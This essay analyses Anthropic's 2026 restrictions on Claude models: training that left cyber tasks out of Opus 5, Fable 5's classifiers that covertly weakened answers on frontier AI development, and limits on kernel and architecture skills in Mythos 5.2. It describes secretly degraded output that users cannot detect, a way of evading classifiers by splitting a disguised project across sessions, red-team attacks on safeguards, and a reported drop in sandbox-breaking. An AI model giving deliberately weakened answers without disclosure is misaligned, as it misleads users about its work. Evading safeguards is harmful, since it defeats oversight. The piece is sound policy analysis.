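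A model that stalls like this could also fail at writing long exploits. Anthropic ran ExploitBench with and without automatically prompting the model to continue when it gave up early. Prompting raised Opus 5's average only from 9.62 to 10.14 milestones, so giving up early explains little of the gap on that test. Prompting would not have helped a model caught in a loop.

The UK AI Security Institute found a smaller difference between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 when it tested an early version of Opus 5 on simulated networks. Opus 5 completed an attack on a simulated company in 8 of 10 attempts, comparable to Mythos 5. On a similar network with basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, further than any earlier model, but completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. The institute judged the two models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks once they were inside.

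The institute builds these networks with common weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused credentials. Getting through them probably takes persistence and ordinary system administration skills more than new exploits. Being poor at writing exploits may therefore do little to stop a model from attacking such networks, because it can rely on general agentic skill.

By November the gap between Anthropic's two lines of models had narrowed. Mediasat's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 AI models* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 found 10.2% more vulnerabilities than Opus 5.5 on one of Anthropic's tests, while the two were roughly level on the others. If Anthropic also kept cyber tasks out of Opus 5.5's training, general improvement closed most of the gap within months. But Anthropic may have started to include them, in which case the result isn't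 evidence about the effect of leaving them out.

### What the cyber results suggest about research

A developer could treat machine learning research the same way, by continuing to train a model on software, data analysis and office work but leaving out tasks in which the model trains other models or designs experiments on them. If research skill follows the same pattern as hacking skill, the model would still get better at debugging, profiling and running experiments. It might lag at the most specialised work, such as writing programs for AI chips.

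The lag would probably be less useful in research than in hacking. An attacker can do little with a flaw until somebody writes the exploit, so weakness at that step can hold up the whole attack. Research has no single step like this. A model that does only the engineering already speeds up the people who choose the experiments. Anthropic writes in the Opus 5 card that acceleration within the company is "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment".

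Opus 5 does not test this idea, because the training Anthropic says it avoided was on cyber tasks. In AI research, the model matched Mythos 5. On a harder version of the test in which a model speeds up a training program, Opus 5 made the program 14 times as fast on average, while Mythos 5 made it 8 times as fast.

### A hidden limit on building frontier models

The restriction on research in Fable 5 acted on requests rather than on the model's training. Anthropic released one model in two configurations in June 2026, Mythos 5 for vetted partners and Fable 5 for everyone. Their *System Card* (2026) describes classifiers that look for requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model by training on its answers, or frontier model development. The last category includes building pipelines that prepare text for pretraining, building infrastructure that spreads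 training over many chips, and designing the chips.

A user who asked Fable 5 for help with an attack on a computer system would see that an older model was answering instead. At first, a user who asked for help with frontier development would see nothing unusual. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who publishes as thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Anthropic's original description. Fable 5 would still respond helpfully, but Anthropic would make it less effective by methods such as these:

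- Prompt modification changes the text that reaches the model, for instance by adding an instruction.
- A steering vector is a list of numbers added to the model's internal activity, which pushes its behaviour in a chosen direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains only a small set of weights, such as an adapter, which the developer can switch on for some requests and not others.

All of these methods leave the full ability in the original weights, so the measure was a restriction, even though it worked partly inside the model.

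Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, the limit would apply to roughly 30% of their requests. The true share was probably lower, because AI developers probably send far more traffic than the average customer.

Hiding the limit has a technical advantage, because a visible block shows an attacker which requests to rephrase, while a plausible but mediocre answer does not. When Anthropic tests its cyber classifiers, for example, its automated attacker learns of each block and can go back and try another approach.

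But honest users cannot tell when the limit has been applied either. Suppose an engineer asks Fable 5 to implement a new way of dividing a model among chips, and the result runs slower than the old one. She cannot tell whether the idea is bad or Anthropic has weakened the code, and she may abandon a good idea. If the model had openly refused, she would have turned to another model or written the code herself. The doubt also extends to users the limit never affects, because they cannot check that their requests were in the unaffected 99.97%.

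The Digger's *Claude refuses to work on tools that might compete with it* reports that critics called the measure secret sabotage. Anthropic had described the measure in the system card but did not tell customers when it was applied. The card is more than 300 pages long, and few customers read it before asking for help with their code.

After this reaction, Anthropic reportedly apologised, and it revised the card on June 11, two days after the launch. Flagged requests in its apps would now go to the most recent Opus model, then Opus 4.8, and users would see which model had answered. When a program calls Fable 5 directly, Anthropic blocks flagged requests and returns a reason, and developers can choose to have an Opus model answer instead.

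### Safety and competition

Anthropic says it worries that Fable 5 could speed up other developers whose systems pose similar risks to its own but lack the same safeguards. It also says it is unsure how severe the risks of faster AI progress are. Its terms of service already forbid customers from using Claude to build competing models, and it argues that enforcing this rule with classifiers avoids helping those most willing to break it.

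The Digger sees a commercial motive. It says Anthropic's investors expect their return to come from a two-tier world, in which the company keeps the strongest tools and everyone else gets weaker ones. The revised card gives the critics some support, because one of its headings refers to the measure as "competitive use safeguards".

In the LessWrong version of his post, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic may legitimately refuse to help rivals build frontier models, whether for safety, competition or both. He objects only to hiding the restriction, which he calls a serious mistake.

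The restriction alone does not show whether Anthropic is concerned about safety or protecting its market, since either motive would lead it to block the same requests. Exemptions might be better evidence of motive. Vetted organisations can apply for fuller access in cybersecurity and the life sciences, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A similar programme for AI developers with strong safeguards would fit Anthropic's stated worry about careless rivals. But if Anthropic is worried about the overall pace of progress, helping a careful rival is also a risk.

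### Sorting requests by purpose

A classifier can distinguish between uses of the same skill because it acts on each request, whereas removing the skill affects every use. A weather service and an AI company may both need a program that feeds data to thousands of chips without leaving any idle. Both programs draw on the same skill in the model's weights, but the weather service's request mentions air pressure and wind speed, while the AI company's mentions trillions of tokens of text. A developer can therefore block the AI company's request and leave the skill available to the weather service.

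Anthropic makes a similar distinction in cybersecurity. In Opus 5, it allows users to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the form in which programmers write and read a program, but blocks the same search in compiled programs, the machine-readable form that a company ships to its customers. Defenders usually have the source code, whereas attackers often have only the compiled version. The form of the code is therefore evidence of the user's intent, so the classifier does not need to guess it.

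The nearest equivalent for frontier development is probably scale. A student who trains a small language model on one chip and a company that trains a huge one on 50,000 ask many of the same questions, but only the company needs to know how to replace a failed chip without stopping the run. This may be why Anthropic chose distributed training, pretraining pipelines and chip design as its examples, and why it expects the classifiers not to affect the vast majority of AI development and research.

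However, users can easily disguise their purpose. An engineer could ask for the data loader in one session and the code that recovers from chip failures in another, and describe both as parts of a climate simulation. Anthropic addresses this in Fable 5.2 by monitoring use across many requests for patterns of misuse. But each piece of a disguised project may look like legitimate engineering, and refusing every such request would also turn away real climate scientists.

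Classifiers can be hard to defeat when the forbidden request is distinctive. One outside firm spent about 100 hours attacking Opus 5's cyber safeguards and completed only one of its sample tasks. But those tasks involved harmful attacks on computer systems, and a request for ransomware is much harder to disguise than a request for a data loader.

### The restriction after Fable 5

Whether the restriction on frontier development still applies is unclear. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes additional safeguards in domains "such as biology and cybersecurity". In November, Help Net Security described blocks in the same two fields for Fable 5.2. Neither description mentions frontier development or says that Anthropic has withdrawn the restriction.

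It is also unclear how often the classifier flags requests by mistake. Anthropic wrote at the launch of Fable 5 that it had put coverage ahead of precision to release the model sooner, so some false alarms were likely. The 0.03% estimate covers all affected traffic, including requests flagged by mistake. If the classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary request in 10,000, those mistakes would make up a third of the total.

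The later figures concern other subjects. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer blocks in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. If so, many of the earlier blocks must have been unnecessary.

The visible version of the restriction also protects only while the substitute model is weaker than the one it replaces. In June, Anthropic sent flagged requests to the most recent Opus model. A month later that was Opus 5, which Anthropic itself assessed as comparable to Mythos 5 at AI research. Unless Anthropic kept Opus 4.8 as the substitute or restricted Opus 5 too, users whose requests were flagged would have lost almost no capability.

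In cybersecurity, Anthropic avoided this problem by keeping an older model as a fallback. When Fable 5.2 blocks a cyber request, Opus 4.8 answers it, even though Anthropic has since released two newer Opus models. A developer could do the same for research, but the substitute would fall further behind the main model with every release, and false alarms would hurt honest users more.

### Holding back research skills in Mythos 5.2

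Help Net Security reports that in November, while training the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic limited gains in certain research capabilities that could accelerate AI development. These include optimising kernels, the short programs that control an AI chip, and improving the architecture of language models. The model performs roughly on par with Opus 5.5 in these areas, and Anthropic says the changes did not affect related capabilities such as agentic coding.

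If that is right, it is the most direct evidence from a deployed model against the claim that these capabilities are inseparable from general ones. A developer would have held back part of machine learning engineering while the closely related general skill kept improving. The restriction would also be more robust than the one on Fable 5, because jailbreaking the model or stealing its weights would not remove it.

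Outside evidence supports the claim that the released model is weaker at research than it might have been. METR tested an early version that was "stronger on AI R&D capabilities than the released model", according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic weakened the model to stay below its own threshold for research automation, since Anthropic estimated its rate of progress at 1.88 times the earlier trend and the threshold is 2. Anthropic confirms that it limited some research skills, but the motive is Mowshowitz's guess.

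General agentic skill also seems to have survived. According to Mediasat, an Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to build a prototype operating system from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents (copies of itself and other helpers), which wrote, tested and reviewed code for eight days. The resulting system starts up on a laptop and has a windowed interface, file storage and network drivers.

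Test scores are less clear. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by thezvi, collects figures showing Fable 5.2 slightly ahead of Opus 5.5 on two tests of coding and command-line work, with 67.6% against 66.4% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 60% against 58% on CursorBench. It scored lower on ProgramBench, with 85.6% against 91.2%, but much higher on scientific tasks at the command line, with 74.6% against 58.7%. The combination of small gains in coding and a large gain in science could be a side effect of the restriction, or it could equally mean that Opus 5.5 was already unusually good at coding.

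The capability Anthropic held back is also narrow. Kernels are among the most specialised parts of machine learning engineering, so restricting them should do the least damage to other capabilities. Debugging a training run, analysing noisy results and managing a long series of experiments are much closer to the agentic coding that Anthropic wanted to keep.

Anthropic's restriction slowed the growth of a skill that was already strong, but did not reduce it to a harmless level. On Anthropic's kernel test, Opus 5 had already achieved a 449-fold speed-up, and Anthropic considers a 300-fold speed-up equivalent to 40 hours of human work. If Opus 5.5 is no worse than Opus 5, a model on par with Opus 5.5 can still do more than a week's human work on such a problem.

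The restriction also applies regardless of purpose. A hospital that wants its image-analysis software to run faster needs the same kernel skill as a company training a rival to Claude, and Mythos 5.2 limits both to the level of Opus 5.5. A classifier could have allowed the hospital's request. The hospital loses little now, because it can still use a model as good as Opus 5.5 for the job, but the loss would grow if Anthropic kept the skill at that level while rivals' models improved.

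The early version that METR tested could allow a better experiment. If the restriction is the main difference between it and the released model, Anthropic could test both on kernel design, ordinary software repair and open-ended research. Equal scores on software repair would support the claim that the restriction did not harm other capabilities. Anthropic could then give the released model chip manuals, a timer and a few hundred kernel exercises, and measure how quickly it caught up with the early version.
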